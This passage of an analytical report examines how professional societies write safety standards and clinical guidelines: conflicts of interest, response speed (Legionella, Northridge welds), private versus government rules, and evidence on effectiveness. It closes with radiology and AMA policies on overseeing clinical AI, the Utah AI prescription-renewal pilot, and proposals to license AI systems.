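
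A second reply is that association does not prove cause. Companies may hire doctors who already like their drugs, and an effective drug will attract both more researchers and more recommendations. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of their 21 studies were at risk of this kind of distortion, often because they compared documents about different drugs for different patients. The objection is sound, so the 26 per cent does not measure the effect of money on judgement, but the objection doesn't show that the effect is zero. Documents and testimony established the cause in the Hydrolevel case, but lawsuits seldom force societies to disclose such records.

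Companies also have information that committees need. Manufacturers run most trials of new drugs, and James knew a great deal about cutoffs. But a company can share its data and answer questions without voting. Public comment periods let it do this, and they also let a rival such as Hydrolevel respond.

### Do the remedies work?

Societies have been far more willing to require disclosure of conflicts of interest than to change who makes the decisions. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) covered 46 organisations, three-quarters of them professional societies, that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. The study found 36 public policies, then checked five guidelines from each organisation to see whether the organisation had followed its own rules on the make-up of panels.

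| Rule | Policies with the rule, out of 36 | Organisations that broke their own rule at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members disclose their interests | 36 | no figure |
| Most panel members have no conflict | 16 | 12 of 16 |
| No chair or co-chair has a conflict | 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Conflicted members do not vote on related recommendations | 14 | no figure |
| Conflicted members do not work on the related section | 12 | no figure |
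| Members give up financial interests before starting | 5 | no figure |

Brems and colleagues counted every conflict that an author disclosed, including ones the society may have considered irrelevant to the guideline, so some of the apparent breaches were probably harmless. The majority rule is still a weak constraint, because three-quarters of the societies that have one broke it at least once in five guidelines.

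Newer work has found similar policies. Xun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*, collected guideline manuals available by September 2021. All 54 with a conflict-of-interest policy required disclosure, but only 35 addressed what to do about a conflict after disclosure. Of the 28 manuals that covered funding, 14 required authors to state that the funders' views had not affected the recommendations, an assurance that is easy to give and nearly impossible to check. Only five recommended restricting the funders' role.

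Disclosure helps outsiders look for bias, and most of the studies described here depended on it. But it relies on honesty, and nearly a third of authors whose disclosures were checked had left payments out. An editorial published with Moynihan's study, reported by Medical Xpress (2020), called for societies to use Open Payments instead of the "honor system" and to recruit leaders largely free of ties. Checking names against this public database is easy, at least for American doctors.

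Recusal can fail even when the member obeys the rule, because a rule against voting does little if the member can still write the draft or brief the people who vote. In 1972, James stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion of Hydrolevel's complaint but still supplied the warning at the end of ASME's reply.

A balance rule limits how many committee seats any one interest can hold, but it can miss ties between interests. ANSI's customary limit for a safety committee, for example, is a third of the seats. Hardin worked for an insurer and James for a manufacturer, so they would normally have counted as separate interests. But ITT, a conglomerate, owned a controlling stake in Hardin's employer and bought James's employer within the year. The subcommittee's balance also had no effect on its chairman's reply to a letter, because he answered it alone.

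The most encouraging evidence comes from Campsall and colleagues, who listed 18 procedures for managing conflicts of interest and asked societies which ones they used. For each additional procedure, a society's guidelines contained 9 per cent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 per cent more against them. Societies reported using between 5 and 17 procedures. If the 9 per cent reduction applied at every step, a society with 17 would make about a third as many favourable recommendations as one with 5 (0.91¹² ≈ 0.32). That seems too large an effect for the procedures alone. Societies with strict policies may also be more sceptical of new drugs, or work in fields with fewer of them. Also, more than a third of the guidelines came from organisations that did not answer the survey.

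Societies still vary widely in how they handle funding and conflicts of interest. Four drug companies, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and UCB, paid for the *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America*. The guideline states that the funders had no influence, and a central review found no conflict serious enough to limit anyone's part in the decisions. European dental societies paid for *Deep caries management*, a guideline on treating advanced tooth decay, entirely from their own funds. Members with a conflict did not vote at its consensus conference in June 2025, and an independent moderator ran the meeting. However, independent assessors reviewed only the coordinators' declarations of interest, and the coordinators reviewed everyone else's. The dental societies' method clearly protects better against capture, but that does not prove that their recommendations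 are more accurate.

The Council of Medical Specialty Societies, an umbrella body for US specialist societies, has also updated its code on members' dealings with companies. The programme for its November 2025 annual meeting included a session on applying the new version (CMSS, 2025).

Researchers could test the remedies directly by giving two panels, one with industry ties and one without, the same evidence about the same drug and comparing their recommendations. Repeating this across a few dozen drugs would remove most of the confounding that weakens the existing studies. Varying the mix of professions on the panels would also test for guild interest.

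## How quickly do societies act, and how good is what they write?

A committee with no conflicts of interest can still write its rules too late or on weak evidence. In the six cases below, one society published its rules before the technology was common, and another took 35 years to publish after the harm was clear. In American cardiology, fewer than one in ten recommendations are supported by several randomised trials. Even so, when clinics try to apply a guideline, care usually improves, typically by 6 to 14 percentage points.

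| Technology | Clear evidence of harm, or wide use | First national society document on safety | Binding force | Delay to the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 1880: 170 recorded explosions | 1915: ASME's code | 1917 in California, then state by state | 35 years |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Mid-1970s: malpractice insurers begin to leave | 1986: ASA standard | No general law; pressure from courts and insurers | About 11 years |
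| Mammography | 1985: survey finds uneven images and doses | 1987: ACR accreditation | 1994: federal law | 2 years |
| Teleradiology | 2000s: widespread night-time use | 1994: ACR standard | State licensing laws bind the doctors | None; the standard came first |
| Legionella in building water | 1976: Philadelphia outbreak | 2000: ASHRAE guideline; 2015: ASHRAE standard | 2015–16 in New York; 2017 for Medicare hospitals and nursing homes | 24 years; 39 to the standard |
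| Welded steel frames | 1994: Northridge earthquake | 1995: interim guidelines | 1994: emergency change to the model building code | 19 months |

The starting dates are matters of judgement. Boilers had killed people for decades before 1880, for example, so 35 years is a minimum.

### Legionnaires' disease

In July 1976 nearly 2,000 people attended an American Legion veterans' conference at a Philadelphia hotel, and 182 of them fell ill, according to the National Academies' *Management of Legionella in Water Systems* (2020). Twenty-nine died. Within about six months government scientists had found the cause, a bacterium they named Legionella. It grows in warm, still water, and people catch the disease by breathing in droplets from showers, fountains or the cooling towers that carry heat out of large air-conditioned buildings.

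Many of the engineers who design these systems belong to the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE). The society published its first guideline on the disease in 2000, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Legionella Management in Building Water Systems*. By then Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had been advising building owners for seven years. ASHRAE's Standard 188 followed in 2015. The committee's chair, Paul Lindahl, described it in an ASHRAE announcement as the first American industry standard on preventing the disease.

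Standard 188 requires a building to have a team that maps the water system, finds places where bacteria could grow, sets controls such as temperature and disinfectant levels, checks them and keeps records. The team decides whether to test the water for Legionella. In guidance published the same year, the American Industrial Hygiene Association, the society behind the 10 ppm benzene limit, instead advised owners to test regularly, and to disinfect a cooling tower at once if a millilitre of its water yielded more than 1,000 bacterial colonies.

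The two societies could disagree because the evidence was thin. Nobody has established a safe level of Legionella. A widely copied rule, to act when 30 per cent of a building's samples test positive, comes from a 1983 study, and the National Academies found that nobody had validated it elsewhere. Safety aims also conflicted, because water above about 50°C kills the bacterium but water above about 43°C can scald. The plumbing code in force in much of the country requires public washbasins to deliver water between 29 and 43°C, almost exactly the range in which Legionella grows.

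Legionnaires' disease is harder to trace to its source than a boiler explosion. It looks much like other kinds of pneumonia, and investigators usually need a culture from the patient's lungs to match the bacteria to a particular cooling tower. *Lessons learned on access, equity, and collaboration* (Ratcliffe, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) describes 80 patients with positive urine tests in a 2025 outbreak in Harlem. Laboratories received cultures from only 25 of them, and three were positive.

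The standard gained legal force only after another outbreak. In the summer of 2015, 138 people fell ill in the South Bronx and 16 died. New York City and then the state ordered owners to register their cooling towers, test them every 90 days and follow a maintenance plan in line with Standard 188. ASHRAE had left testing optional. In June 2017 Medicare required hospitals and nursing homes to have a plan for controlling Legionella, and endorsed the standard. Michigan requires health facilities to follow it too, according to ASHRAE's *standard 188 2021 fact sheet*.

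More owners now comply, but the evidence on illness is discouraging. The share of New York State's towers that met the rules rose from 30 per cent in 2017 to 67 per cent in 2018. But the share of New York City's towers in which officials found Legionella stayed roughly level over the first two years, typically below 30 per cent. The Harlem outbreak made 118 people ill and killed seven, and investigators traced it to two towers, one of them at a public hospital. According to *Legionnaires' survivors point blame at NYC officials for another summer outbreak* (Hong, 2026), an outbreak on the Upper East Side in 2026 made 92 people ill and killed nine, and more than 75 towers there tested positive.

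That August the governor signed a law requiring towers to be certified twice a year (BKReader, *Gov. Hochul Signs Stronger Cooling Tower Safety Law*). The city also planned to pursue owners who had never registered their towers (CBS News, *NYC Mayor Mamdani announces plan to prevent Legionnaires' disease after deadly outbreak*), more than a decade after registration became compulsory. In September more cases appeared in the Bronx, despite a new law requiring more testing (Daniel, 2026, *Legionnaires’ cases show up in the Bronx despite new law*).

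Reported cases across the country have generally risen since the early 2000s, with a peak in 2018, according to the CDC's *Legionellosis Surveillance and Trends*. Maphosa reports in *Surge in Legionnaires Disease in North Carolina, 2025* that the state found 316 cases that year, 72 per cent above its ten-year median. Doctors now test for the disease more often and the population is older, so the rise does not prove that the standard has failed.

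The most encouraging evidence comes from the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had its own rules by 2008, seven years before Standard 188. The 2014 version requires hospitals to keep hot-water pipes above 51°C and to test at least ten hot and ten cold outlets in each building every three months. Between 2014 and 2016 the rate of disease caught during overnight stays fell, while the rate among veterans infected elsewhere rose. Better diagnosis would probably have raised both rates, so the rules may well have helped, though there were few hospital cases. Stricter national law has not clearly worked better in the Netherlands, which regulated building water after an outbreak in 1999 killed 32 people and where the case rate was still rising in 2017.

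### The steel frames that cracked at Northridge

Many tall buildings in California have welded steel frames with rigid joints between beams and columns. In a strong earthquake, the beams are meant to absorb energy by bending permanently near the joints without breaking. Engineers considered these frames among the safest structures they could build.

On 17 January 1994 a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles. No steel-framed building of this kind collapsed, and most looked undamaged. But when inspectors removed wall panels and fireproofing, they found cracked welds in more than 100 buildings, some still under construction.

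The model building code had prescribed the joint in detail since the late 1980s, based mostly on laboratory tests of smaller beams than builders were using by 1994. The usual welding wire also produced brittle welds. Some warning came in December 1993, when Michael Engelhardt and a colleague at the University of Texas published tests in which several of these joints broke early. The Structural Engineers Association of California, a professional society, had written the recommendations on which the code's earthquake rules were based, so its members were partly correcting their own work.

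The association joined with a non-profit engineering council and a group of California universities to find a remedy, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for the research. In September 1994 the building officials who published the model code withdrew the prescribed joint. Designers then had to show by testing that a joint would work. The engineers' group issued interim guidelines in August 1995 and final ones in 2000.

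The later tests measured drift, the distance one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below, divided by the height between them. A joint in the most demanding class of frame had to survive a drift of 0.04, or 16 centimetres in a storey 4 metres high. One successful design trims the edges of the beam a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there rather than at the weld. Others use tougher welds or extra plates. The American Institute of Steel Construction, the steel fabricators' trade association, wrote the new requirements into the standard that building codes cite.

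These tests are good evidence that the new joints bend as intended, but since Northridge, no earthquake has shaken a large American city full of them as hard. The older buildings also remain a risk, as old boilers did after 1915. Santa Monica did not order owners to strengthen such frames until 2017, and it gave them 20 years.

### Why some responses were faster

The number of deaths does not explain the differences in speed. The cracked joints at Northridge killed nobody, and engineers had new rules within two years. Legionnaires' disease kills people every year, but ASHRAE took 24 years to publish a guideline on it.

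It mattered more whether people could see the fault and agree on its cause. A cracked weld is an obvious fault, and a laboratory can reproduce it in days. But engineers could not agree on how much Legionella was dangerous, or even on whether to test for it.

Cost also mattered, especially who had to pay it. The structural engineers did not have to pay for the research or the stronger joints. Insurers gave anaesthetists discounts for complying, and the ASA required oximeters only after hospitals had bought them. The boiler code exempted most existing boilers, which made it cheaper to accept. Members resist most when a rule would measure their performance, as radiologists did when the Institute of Medicine proposed collecting data on how accurately they read mammograms. Teleradiology was different because the ACR's rules could also protect its members from competitors, which gave it a reason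 to act early.

Voting slows societies down. ASHRAE's committee worked on Standard 188 for about ten years, through several rounds of public comment. A member of one fire-safety committee described its procedure to Cheit as "decisionmaking by town meeting". By contrast, Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit company that tests products for manufacturers, often had a standard ready within weeks or months. Its own engineers wrote the drafts, and it could not charge for certifying a product until a standard existed.

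Six well-known cases cannot firmly establish any of this. They also miss the longest delays, because they leave out the technologies for which no society ever wrote a rule.

### Private bodies and government compared

The best comparison of private and government standards is Cheit's study of four hazards for which a private body and a federal agency had each written a safety standard. Between September 1984 and July 1985 he conducted 72 detailed interviews, read the records and watched one private committee revise its standard. He chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, to see the best that private standards might achieve.

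The data were too poor for him to calculate each rule's costs and benefits precisely, so he called a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs were not much higher than those benefits.

| Hazard | Private standard | Verdict | Government rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association | Too lax | OSHA | Reasonable |
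| Fires aboard aircraft | National Fire Protection Association | Too strict | Federal Aviation Administration | Too strict |
| Woodstoves | Underwriters Laboratories | Reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Too strict |
| Gas space heaters | American Gas Association's laboratories, with ANSI | Reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Reasonable |

The private standard came first in all four cases. The fire association first considered aircraft extinguishers almost 30 years before the aviation agency adopted a formal rule. OSHA began its rule on grain elevators after a series of explosions killed 65 people in 1977, and took almost ten years to finish it. Agencies sometimes acted quickly. After a fatal fire on an Air Canada flight, the aviation agency went from proposal to final rule in less than a year, dismissing doubts about whether household smoke detectors would work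 on aircraft.

The case of grain dust shows why the private standard could be too lax. An explosion often starts small and spreads by igniting dust that has settled on floors and rafters. The fire association's engineers wrote strict rules about equipment that could cause a spark, but left sweeping up the dust to managers. OSHA required owners to control the dust. Cheit thought the association took its approach partly because engineers prefer to regulate machines and are reluctant to regulate the people who use them.

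Government pressure improved a private standard for gas heaters. An unvented heater can use up the oxygen in a closed room and give off carbon monoxide. A cheap sensor could shut the heater off in time, but the private committee would not require it. In public, members worried about antitrust law because the only maker of the sensor was a European firm. Privately, they feared that the requirement would put American manufacturers at a disadvantage and that a failed sensor would lead to lawsuits. After the government required the sensor, the committee added it to its standard, and the government later withdrew its own rule as no longer necessary.

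Cheit concluded that neither the agencies nor the private bodies were better overall. The agencies tended to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, while the private bodies made mistakes in both directions. The private bodies knew far more about the technology but much less about injuries. Some relied on newspaper clippings, while the product safety commission collected reports from hospital emergency rooms every day. The anaesthetists' files of closed malpractice claims were an unusual attempt by a profession to learn more about injuries.

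Four pairs are a small sample, and Cheit could choose only hazards on which both a private body and an agency had acted. If agencies step in mainly where a private standard already exists and someone finds it inadequate, private bodies will look early and lax in any such sample. The paired standards also influenced each other, as with the heaters. Cheit's verdicts rest on informed judgements of each rule's likely effects, not on measured changes in deaths or injuries. He acknowledged most of these limits.

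An early standard may also do little good. By the late 1970s the fire association had neglected its rules on aircraft extinguishers so badly that they were practically useless. A private committee kept the surface temperature of gas heaters on its agenda for over 20 years without apparent effect.

Most of the professional societies in the first table waited for accidents or poor results before acting, as the agencies Cheit studied did. But they kept revising their standards afterwards, as his private bodies did. The ASA amended its monitoring standard several times within 13 years, whereas OSHA's original benzene limit still applies to some work.

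### How long guidelines last, and what supports them

Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2001) checked whether 17 medical guidelines that a US government agency had published in the 1990s were still current, by surveying the experts who had written them and searching for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not decide about the last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised reviewing each one every three years. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the five-year cycle of a body like the ACR will leave many outdated documents in use.

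Individual recommendations last longer than whole guidelines, because a single outdated passage can make a guideline out of date. Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014) followed 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines and found that 92 per cent were still valid after one year and 78 per cent after four.

Cardiology offers the best view of the evidence behind the advice, because its societies grade each recommendation. Level A means support from several randomised trials or a combined analysis of them, and level C means mostly expert opinion or case studies. Pierluigi Tricoci and colleagues (2009) found that of 2,711 recommendations in current guidelines from the two main American heart organisations, 314 were level A and 1,246 were level C. Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise a decade later:

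| Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2019 study | 2,930 | 8.5% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| European, 2019 study | 3,399 | 14.2% | 31.0% | 54.8% |

Cardiology has more large trials than most of medicine, so these shares are probably not unusually low. Advice can be right without trials behind it. Anaesthetists don't need a randomised trial to know that they should check whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. But weakly supported advice changes more often. Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) checked whether 619 of the American heart guidelines' strongest recommendations remained in the next edition. Of those supported by several randomised trials, 90.5 per cent remained, compared with 73.7 per cent of those based on opinion.

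### Living guidelines

A society normally revises a whole document every few years. With a living guideline, a standing team searches for new studies continually, often every month, and revises individual recommendations as soon as the evidence for them changes. Readers always see the current version online.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, expert panels issued treatment guidance within weeks, far faster than the ACR's 24-month cycle. On 16 June 2020 British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended the drug nine days later. The World Health Organization took 11 weeks to publish its first living guideline on Covid drugs, partly because it waited for a combined analysis of several trials.

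The pandemic was an unusually favourable test of living guidelines. Trials finished at record speed, governments paid for the work, and doctors were desperate for advice. Australia's Covid guideline team, which issued updates weekly at first, stopped when its funding ended. Evidence that living guidelines are faster in ordinary times comes mostly from the teams that run them, and there is little controlled research on whether patients do better under them. Continuous searching wastes effort in a field where a new trial appears once in ten years, and busy doctors may miss changes that come often.

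A living document would also be hard to write into law. A statute that cited one edition would soon fall behind the text online, and one that adopted every future change would, like Maine's boiler bill, let the society amend the law.

### Do guidelines change what people do?

Guidelines can change practice when hospitals and clinics work to apply them, but publishing them is seldom enough. Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell (1993) reviewed 59 evaluations of guidelines, and all but four found significant improvements in how doctors delivered care. Only 11 measured patients' health, and nine of those found an improvement.

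In a larger review of 235 studies of efforts to put guidelines into practice, Grimshaw and colleagues (2004) found that the typical gain was modest. The figures below come from the review's cluster-randomised trials, which assigned whole clinics or groups of doctors to one method or another.

| Method | Typical gain in recommended care |
|---|---|
| Reminders to doctors | 14.1 percentage points |
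| Printed educational materials | 8.1 percentage points |
| Feedback on doctors' own performance | 7.0 percentage points |
| Combinations that included visits by trained educators | 6.0 percentage points |

If half of patients were receiving the recommended care, reminders would typically raise the share to about 64 per cent. The figure for printed materials comes from only four trials and is probably too high. Researchers and journals are also more likely to publish successes than failures, and a society that only posts a document on its website would probably see a smaller gain.

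Improvements in health are smaller and harder to find than improvements in care. Marjolein Lugtenberg and colleagues (2009) reviewed 20 studies of Dutch guidelines. Of the 19 that measured care, 17 found significant improvements. Of the nine that measured patients' health, six found small improvements.

Arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 10 to 8 per cent, and a guideline raises its use from 50 to 60 per cent of patients. Deaths across all patients fall from 9.0 to 8.8 per cent. A trial would need roughly 320,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, even if it randomised patients individually. A guideline could save thousands of lives across a country, but no single hospital or study of ordinary size could detect the effect.

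## What have the professions that use AI decided about it?

The professions that use AI have mostly decided that a licensed human must check its output and answer for the result. Radiologists have turned that principle into the most detailed procedures, but these contain no accuracy targets and nobody enforces them yet. The American Medical Association has focused mostly on who may make medical decisions, and in November 2026 it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. Lawyers and engineers needed to write less new guidance, because courts and state boards could already punish them for signing bad work.

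### The radiologists' practice parameter

The American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote its Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which works on the computer systems that store and move medical images. ACR (2025) released a draft for comment on 15 August 2025. Its council approved the final text in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Radiologists had already been using AI for years. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

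SIIM (2026) called the document an "operating manual". For example, if a hospital wants software to flag suspected bleeding in the brain on CT scans, the doctor requesting it, called the "clinical champion", takes the request to the hospital's AI governance group. At least one member should be a physician qualified to use the tool, and the others should come from fields such as medical physics, computing, administration and law. The ACR advises against letting the champion sit on the group, and doesn't expect a developer to take part when the group discusses its product.

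Local experts then test the tool on the hospital's own data, using measures of success agreed in advance. They can run it on a system cut off from patient care, or give it to a few radiologists first. If the group approves it, the hospital adds it to an inventory that includes its version number, intended purpose, test results and a log of who has had training. After that, the hospital should track how the tool performs and review any patient harm it may have contributed to.

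Testing on local data is probably the most valuable of these steps, but a small hospital will struggle to do it well. If 5 per cent of its head CTs show a bleed, 200 scans will contain about 10. A tool that catches nine of them has a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to nearly 100 per cent. To measure it to within 5 points either way, the hospital would need about 138 bleeds:

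1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

That means about 2,800 ordinary scans. The hospital could search its archive for known bleeds instead, but a radiologist would still have to confirm each one.

The ACR's AI parameter lets each hospital set its own passing score, whereas in mammography every facility's test images must reach the same one. Two hospitals could therefore follow the parameter and reach opposite decisions about the same software. Some variation is unavoidable, because more false alarms are acceptable from a tool that sorts a worklist than from one that helps make a diagnosis. But the ACR could have set minimum scores for the most common uses, and it has not.

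The ACR also made one of the most useful checks optional, saying that practices "may" track how often radiologists accept or override the software's results. When computer-aided detection failed to improve mammography, the researchers suspected that radiologists had relied on it too heavily, a problem that only a record of how radiologists respond to the software's advice would reveal.

The ACR recommends extra oversight, such as review by the hospital's research ethics board, for tools that the FDA does not regulate, including chatbots and other generative AI. It warns that large general-purpose imaging models can behave unpredictably, have had little clinical testing and leave malpractice liability unclear.

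### Who may use the software, and who is liable

Under the parameter, only a "qualified end-user" should use imaging AI, meaning a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without it. The safety argument is strong, because a person who can't read a scan can't tell when the software has misread it. But the rule also keeps the work with people who already do it. A family doctor in a remote clinic who can't interpret chest X-rays alone is not supposed to rely on an AI that reads them well, even with no radiologist to call.

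The World Health Organization reached a different conclusion for tuberculosis. Since 2021 it has accepted software in place of a human reader when health workers screen people aged 15 and over with chest X-rays, largely because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. Without the software, patients there would often get no reading. American hospitals can usually buy a remote reading within hours, so the ACR's rule does less harm in the United States, though it may still do some where radiologists are scarce.

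Like the ACR's other documents, the parameter opens with a disclaimer that it is not a legal standard of care. A footnote cites a case in which this disclaimer worked against doctors. In a 2013 dispute between two Iowa medical societies and the state's nursing board, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an older ACR standard as a national rule on who may carry out live X-ray procedures, because the college itself had described its standards as educational. A society that disclaims legal force to protect its members from lawsuits has a harder time using the same document to keep other professions from doing the same work.

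The ACR says practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they give with AI. That should make them careful about what they buy, but it also holds radiologists responsible for software whose developer may never have disclosed how it works.

### Assess-AI and ARCH-AI

The ACR runs a registry, Assess-AI, which measures how often an AI tool agrees with the radiologists who use it. According to ACR (2026), a hospital's system sends the registry the software's result and the radiologist's report, with the patient's identity removed. A language model reads the report and extracts the finding, such as "bleed" or "no bleed". The registry checks whether the two match, tracks the rate of agreement over time and compares it with the rate at other hospitals that use AI for the same job. Staff can look up the cases of disagreement on their own system. In May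 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks.

Comparing the software's results with radiologists' reports can catch a sudden change, such as results that differ from the reports far more often after the hospital replaces its scanners. As a measure of accuracy, the comparison has three weaknesses. First, a simple rate of agreement can look excellent for a useless tool. If 50 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, software that never flags anything will match about 950 of the reports, or 95 per cent, so the registry has to count agreement separately for scans with and without the disease. Second, the radiologist can be wrong, and when the radiologist and the software miss the same bleed, the registry counts a success. Third, the radiologist may have seen the software's result before writing the report, so agreement will be higher in a department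 that defers to its AI than in one that questions the results.

To earn the ARCH-AI designation, a facility must set up a governance group, keep an inventory of its AI tools, test them and fit them into its working routine. The ACR says both ARCH-AI and the parameter cover "stop rules", meaning conditions for switching a tool off. But the adopted parameter has no such term and only requires the governance group to oversee the retirement of models "as necessary".

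By June 2026, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled in Assess-AI, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. The ACR has accredited thousands of CT facilities, so the registry reaches a small minority of the places that could use it. Backers of the next step, a formal accreditation programme for AI, expect the ACR's council to vote on it in spring 2027. Tessa Cook, who led the drafting of the parameter, said the process had started but plenty of work remained.

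All results so far are process measures, such as the number of sites enrolled. The registry's data come from the scan and the report, so they can show that a tool has changed but not whether patients did better because the hospital noticed the change.

### The American Medical Association, 2018 to 2026

The AMA's policies, by contrast, determine what it will argue for before Congress, state legislatures and federal agencies. Its House of Delegates, where state and specialty societies have votes, adopts the policies, and doctors face no penalty for ignoring them.

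The AMA passed its first AI policy in June 2018. It called the technology "augmented intelligence", a term it still uses, which implies that the machine adds to the doctor. The delegates asked for tools that were clinically validated, transparent and designed with doctors in mind. A year later, they wanted insurers to pay only for tools with good clinical evidence, and they opposed any rule that would force doctors to use AI or bear its cost without adequate payment. They also argued that the developer of an autonomous system must accept liability when it fails, and carry insurance for it.

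Chatbots made those policies look thin. In November 2023 the AMA board approved a set of principles that covered generative AI, but delegates could not agree on a full policy the following June and put the matter off until their November meeting, The Hospitalist reported. The text that they eventually adopted appears among the policies reprinted with a resolution by Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*. It has three provisions that matter here:

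- Voluntary compliance by AI companies "is not sufficient", so the AMA wants binding national rules.
- Specialty societies are best placed to set the standards for AI in their own fields.
- A qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to step in or overrule the AI, and "qualified human" means a licensed physician.

The first and second provisions are in some tension, because the AMA does not trust developers to regulate themselves but proposes that doctors write the rules for doctors. The third seems to go further than patient safety requires, because in about half of US states a nurse practitioner can prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and so could presumably check an AI's prescription.

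In June 2025, the AMA added a policy that clinical AI should give doctors clear reasons for its results and that an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, should verify the algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA adopts new AI policy*. The delegates added that an explanation is no substitute for a clinical trial. By 2026, 81 per cent of physicians in an AMA survey were using AI at work, about double the 2023 share, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

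The AMA made its most specific demands at its June 2026 meeting, and they concern insurers. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), the AMA wants insurers that use AI to refuse payment to disclose the AI's clinical logic and sources and the software version. It also wants the tool audited at least once a year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. It opposes any use of AI in place of a physician's review of these decisions. The delegates "highly recommended" training for doctors who use AI to write their clinical notes, but did not call for audits of the notes. Insurers, unlike doctors, have a motive to refuse claims, but a wrong note can also hurt a patient.

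### Prescription renewals in Utah

Much of the contention in the June debate was over a pilot scheme in Utah. The state has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product under agreed conditions. In January 2026 Politico reported that the office had let Doctronic, a start-up, use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Patients answer the questions a doctor would ask, and the software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The scheme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions but excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Each renewal costs $4.

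Doctronic agreed to two safeguards. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handles that class alone, and the company bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI. It also gave the state a comparison of 500 urgent care cases, in which its software chose the same treatment as doctors 99.2 per cent of the time.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. The review of 250 renewals examines the right task but is small. If the doctors find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (3 ÷ 250, a common rule of thumb for the upper limit when no errors are found). For a class of drug with 10,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to 120 serious errors a year. The rate is probably much lower, but 250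 cases are too few to show it.

Doctors at the AMA meeting objected that renewing a prescription is also a chance to notice that something has changed. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said that renewing drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression or blood clotting was not merely an administrative transaction, according to a MedPage Today report reprinted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). Missing such a change is a real risk, particularly with blood thinners, whose safe dose can depend on how well the kidneys are working. She also mentioned controlled substances, though the pilot excludes the painkillers and stimulants that raise most of that concern. But some patients run out of medicine because they can't get or afford an appointment, and missing a month of blood pressure tablets is dangerous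 too.

Utah could answer much of this question by offering the service to a random half of the patients who ask for it and comparing the two groups' gaps in medication, hospital visits and deaths. Counting the renewals on which the AI and a doctor agreed will not answer it.

### Can a machine hold a licence?

Tyroch, who brought her resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, wanted the AMA to write model laws that would bar AI from prescribing in place of a physician and prohibit licensing AI "providers". In June, the House of Delegates took a milder position, voting to press for laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and have auditable safety data. It also ordered a study of licensing. The family physicians' academy had preferred study to an immediate resolution.

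One reason for the urgency was a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the September 2026 version. A state would license a company to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI, with no human involved in individual cases. The company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once its AI did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would get it automatically on its own sworn statement. Other licensing boards could not restrict the service. The doctor the company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for what the AI does. Idaho and Iowa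 legislators introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

The performance test is the best part of the bill because it requires results. The automatic licence undermines the test, since a company could start treating patients before anyone had checked whether it had passed.

The AMA replied on 13 October with a framework for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under the framework, an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through "demonstrated performance". A footnote defines "licensure" as permission for a system to do a defined clinical job, as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. Bihorac describes the AMA's approach as licensing a function, whereas the Cicero bill would license a provider.

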